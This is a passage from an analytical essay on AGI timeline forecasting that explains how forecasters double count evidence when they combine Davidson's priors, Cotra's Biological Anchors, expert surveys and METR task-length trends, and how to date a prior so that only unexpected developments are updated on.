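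Several weaker pieces of evidence could together give the same factor. Raising the probability from 1 in 10,000 to above 1 in 10 would take six independent results as strong as the sceptic's warning sign, each with a ratio of 3.5. From 4%, the top of Freitas-Groff's range, one such result would be enough.

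## When the same evidence is counted twice

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and then reads two reports, each of which would justify a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own. If the reports draw on separate evidence, the forecaster should multiply the odds by 16, which raises the probability to 64%. If the second report only repeats the first, the forecaster should multiply the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 31%.

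Most real cases fall somewhere in between. The general rule for two pieces of evidence is

joint ratio = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first.

The last term is how many times more probable the second report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given the first report. If it is 2, the forecaster should end up at 47%. A forecaster who double counts uses the second report's full ratio of 4 and ignores its overlap with the first.

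A forecaster can also count a fact twice by choosing a prior with that fact in mind and later adjusting for it. This is harder to notice, because people rarely write down everything they considered when choosing the prior.

### Facts already inside the 2021 prior

Davidson starts from a 1/300 chance of AGI in the first year of research, which implies a 25% chance within a century. A reader who adjusts Davidson's forecast could easily count any of four facts twice. The table shows the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.

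| Fact | Counted once | Counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| AI research is growing by 11% a year | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| AGI needs two separate achievements | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| AGI has a 20% chance of being impossible | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| 64 years of research have failed | 4.2% | 3.6% |

The first row applies only to readers who had AI's growth in mind when they accepted a first-trial probability of 1/300. Davidson warns that someone might choose this probability because they expect research and computing power to grow quickly, or are thinking of past projects that grew unusually fast. He advises such readers to put more weight on calendar-year trials, and says he tried to avoid doing this himself.

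To avoid counting the same growth twice, he subtracts a 4.3% baseline, which he assumes is already reflected in the 1/300. Only growth above that rate raises the forecast.

This works only if the assumption is right. Davidson writes that the baseline should ideally be the average growth of the research efforts behind his 1/300, but he used the figure for American research as a whole. His 11 main examples are all successes, and a field that is succeeding probably attracts researchers faster than an average one. With the 8.6% baseline, which gives 5.1% instead of 8%, the adjustment for fast growth multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 2.0. (Davidson's appendix table for the 8.6% baseline has the label 4.3% by mistake, so it seems to contradict the table in his main text.)

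The choice of baseline also affects compute trials, because Davidson converts his prior for research into a prior for computing power. With a baseline of 8.6% and spending of $1 billion, the exchange-rate method gives 5.7% instead of 8.8%. The lifetime and evolutionary anchors don't use the baseline, so they stay the same.

The first-trial probability of 1/300 already allows for AGI needing several separate achievements. The past technologies Davidson looked at probably needed several too, so their record includes some of the resulting delay. A reader who divides AGI into two achievements should therefore raise the first-trial probability of each to 1/100, which keeps the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%. Leaving each at 1/300 would cut that chance to about 6%, and the chance by 2036 to 1.4%.

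The chance that AGI is impossible can also be counted twice. If the 25% already allowed for it, adding a separate 20% chance of impossibility lowers the 25% to 20%. To get back to 25%, the reader has to raise the first-trial probability to about 1/220, which raises the forecast for 2036 from 3.2% to 4.0%. Davidson mentions this correction in a footnote, but adds that some readers may not have had impossibility in mind when they chose their first number.

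Sceptics who lower Davidson's result because decades of effort have failed are counting those decades twice. Entering them in his formula a second time barely changes the forecast with a prior of 1/300, but it matters more with a higher prior. At 1/100 the forecast falls from 8.9% to 6.6%, and at Laplace's 1/2 it falls from 20% to 11%. Few sceptics would redo the calculation, though. Someone who just halves Davidson's 8% is applying a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 to evidence he has already used.

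A single calculation can also count the same failures twice. Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking how far a run of failures should lower the estimate. But when he spreads his weight over several rules, the failures also shift weight towards the more pessimistic ones, so the estimate drops further than he judged reasonable. In his example, a century of failure lowers the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/500 with a single rule and half a virtual success. If he divides the weight equally between rules that start at 1/200 and 1/600, it falls to 1/550. Using 0.65 virtual successes brings it back to 1/500.

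Double counting is harder to correct when a forecaster uses their sense of a reasonable final probability to choose the inputs, as Davidson says he sometimes did. If expert surveys or the AI systems of 2020 influenced that sense, the prior already contains some of that evidence, and a reader can't tell how much.

### Forecasts that share data and readers

In September 2021, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* listed the main forecasts of transformative AI in one table. A survey of AI researchers implied about a 50% chance by 2060, Cotra's Biological Anchors model gave 50% by 2055, and Davidson's AGI report gave 13% by 2060. Karnofsky used Davidson's report and the growth models mainly to judge whether an early date was too strange to believe. He settled on about 50% by 2060.

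Suppose a forecaster starts at 13% and treats the survey and Cotra's model as independent evidence, each strong enough on its own to raise the probability to 50%. The forecaster would multiply the odds by 6.7 twice and reach 87%. Karnofsky did not do this, and he pointed out that many of his sources came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run.

The sources overlap a good deal. Davidson took his forecasts of prices and spending from Cotra, and both use Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Davidson also cites the first AI Impacts survey as evidence that experts consider AGI feasible, which is part of his case for giving little weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He later suggests surveys as a reason to adjust his result. The dates that researchers gave are new information at that point, but he has already counted their belief that AGI is possible.

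The overlap is even greater with Davidson's 30% chance of explosive growth, because about four fifths of the AI forecast behind it came from Cotra's model. Citing the 30% as a further reason to expect AGI therefore mostly repeats Cotra's forecast.

A single historical event can also support two forecasts. Davidson's ceiling of 1/130 for transformative technologies assumes that history contains two of them. His main text doesn't name them, but the Industrial Revolution is an obvious candidate, and it is also part of the acceleration in world output that Roodman and Hanson extrapolate. A reader who raises a forecast because transformative technologies have happened before, and again because growth has sped up before, may be counting the same event twice. This barely affects Davidson's own estimate, because counting one technology instead of two would lower the ceiling to roughly 1/260, which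 is still above his 1/300.

Correcting an error in shared data can move two forecasts in opposite directions. Cotra and Davidson both relied on the OpenAI study of image recognition, which turned out to understate algorithmic progress. Correcting this makes Cotra's dates earlier. But in Davidson's exchange-rate method, faster algorithmic progress makes research more important relative to computing power. A threefold gain each year would lower his forecast with $100 million of spending from 7% to about 4%.

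The people involved in these forecasts also overlap. In his acknowledgements, Davidson thanks Cotra, Carlsmith, Roodman, Karnofsky and Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys. Agreement between two forecasts is weaker evidence when one forecaster has read the other's draft, though the forecasts can still differ.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were treating one another's timelines as independent when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make them too confident, because they would think they had more evidence than they did. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, surveyed 91 users of two online forums where people discuss AI risk. Respondents most often said they relied on their own timelines or Cotra's. Clarke suspected that some of the other people they named were relying on someone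 else respondents had named.

Lifland's 2021 median of 2060, for example, roughly followed Karnofsky's, and Karnofsky had used the survey of AI researchers, whose median was also about 2060. A reader who averaged the three dates would have counted the researchers' answers up to three times. Karnofsky wrote that he and his colleagues had first heard most of their arguments from other people, and that they had commissioned the technical reports partly to give critics something definite to criticize.

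Checking someone's work adds some evidence, but less than a separate forecast would. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* found his probabilities reasonable given the reports he had linked. This makes it less likely that he misread them, but it is very little evidence about whether the reports are right.

A forecaster's date can also change without any new evidence about AI. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project reports that fixing problems found by two critics moved one median for superhuman coding from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of reaching it by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%, the same drop that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.35 would cause. Anyone who had adopted the old date should switch to the new one, but the correction gave people with their own models no new evidence about AI.

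Forecasters and survey respondents often react to the same events too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how survey participants saw AI progress. Suppose a reader at 35% had already updated on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, reaching 49%. If they then treated the survey participants' revision as new evidence with the same ratio, they would reach 64%.

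Many of the more recent forecasts extrapolate METR's data on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, so an error in the data would affect all of them. METR (2026) explains that a different way of averaging human completion times would raise its estimates of task length by about 25%. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, each of these forecasts would then reach a fixed target about six weeks sooner. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, and including them would raise the estimates further. Long tasks probably have more failures, in which case including them would also make the trend steeper.

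The AI Futures Project's 2025 model drew a related objection. The model allowed task length to grow faster than exponentially, and separately allowed AI to speed up research. A critic argued that the recent acceleration in METR's data couldn't justify both assumptions, because AI's help with research might explain all of it. Lifland replied that the two processes are distinct, since going from very long tasks to even longer ones might be easy even without that help. They may well be distinct, but a modeller still has to decide how much of the past acceleration to attribute to each. Davidson's baseline does this roughly for research growth.

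### Evidence wrongly called "priced in"

Traders say that news is "priced in" when a share price already reflects it. Forecasters use the same term for AI progress that follows a known trend. Some of them then ignore evidence that their prior didn't contain, which is the opposite mistake to double counting.

Whether a forecast already accounts for a trend depends on the forecaster. Kokotajlo could fairly say his forecast had accounted for GPT-4, but the surveyed researchers could not, because their median had barely moved since 2016.

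Even a forecaster who expected the trend to continue should usually update a little when it does. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2036 a 20% chance. They think a scaling trend has a 95% chance of lasting another year if AGI is coming by then, and a 76% chance if it isn't. Overall they give the trend about an 80% chance, so they expect it to continue. When it does, the likelihood ratio is still 1.25, which raises their AGI forecast to 24%. If the trend continues for five years, and each year is independent evidence, their forecast should reach 43%, but it would stay at 20% if they assumed it already accounted for each year's result.

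Forecasts can overlook growth in the number of AI researchers as evidence of progress, or count that evidence twice. People join a field partly because it is making progress, but Davidson acknowledges that his model leaves this signal out and treats extra researchers only as extra effort. A reader may reasonably raise the estimate to account for it, but also adding the full weight of the results that attracted those researchers would count some of the same evidence twice.

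### Dating the prior

A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by recording the date of the prior and the facts that went into it. For each later development, they can then work out what the prior implied would happen and update only on the difference between that and what did happen.

Davidson's imaginary forecaster goes into isolation in 1956, but Davidson's prior dates from 2020, because it includes the failures up to then and his projections for research and computing power. He also lets the forecaster know that AI would last as a serious scientific field, which nobody could have known in 1956. His list of excluded evidence covers the achievements and methods of AI research, researchers' own timelines, and estimates of how much computation AGI needs. The 4% from calendar-year trials excludes all of these, but the 15% from compute trials uses the biological anchors, which are estimates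 of how much computation AGI needs.

The growth of training compute is an example. In Davidson's $1 billion case, the largest training run would have grown by about 1.4 factors of ten between GPT-3 and July 2025, but it grew by 3.2. The unexpected growth is 1.8 factors of ten, which makes the run about 70 times larger than he expected. A reader who updates on the whole 3.2 counts the first 1.4 twice, because Davidson's estimate already includes it. Updating on only the unexpected growth raises his estimate from 4.6% to about 6%, a likelihood ratio of 1.3.

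The better AI systems that came out of those larger runs partly overlap with computing power as evidence. Suppose a reader gives the systems of 2026 a likelihood ratio of 1.8, enough to take 4.6% back to 8.0%. If the reader has already moved to 6% because of computing power, applying the full 1.8 would give about 10%. To avoid counting computing power twice, the reader needs to judge how good the systems are for the amount of computation that went into them. If 1.8 was the right ratio for computing power and the systems together, only about 1.4 is left for the systems.

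The date of the prior can change the direction of the update. The growth in the largest training runs since 2020 is a reason to raise a forecast made in 2021. But a forecaster who extended the fivefold annual trend from July 2025 would have expected the largest run to be about six and a half times the size of Grok 4 by September 2026, and Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run at that point. That shortfall is a reason for this later forecaster to lower their forecast slightly, at least if they think AGI depends on the size of the largest run.
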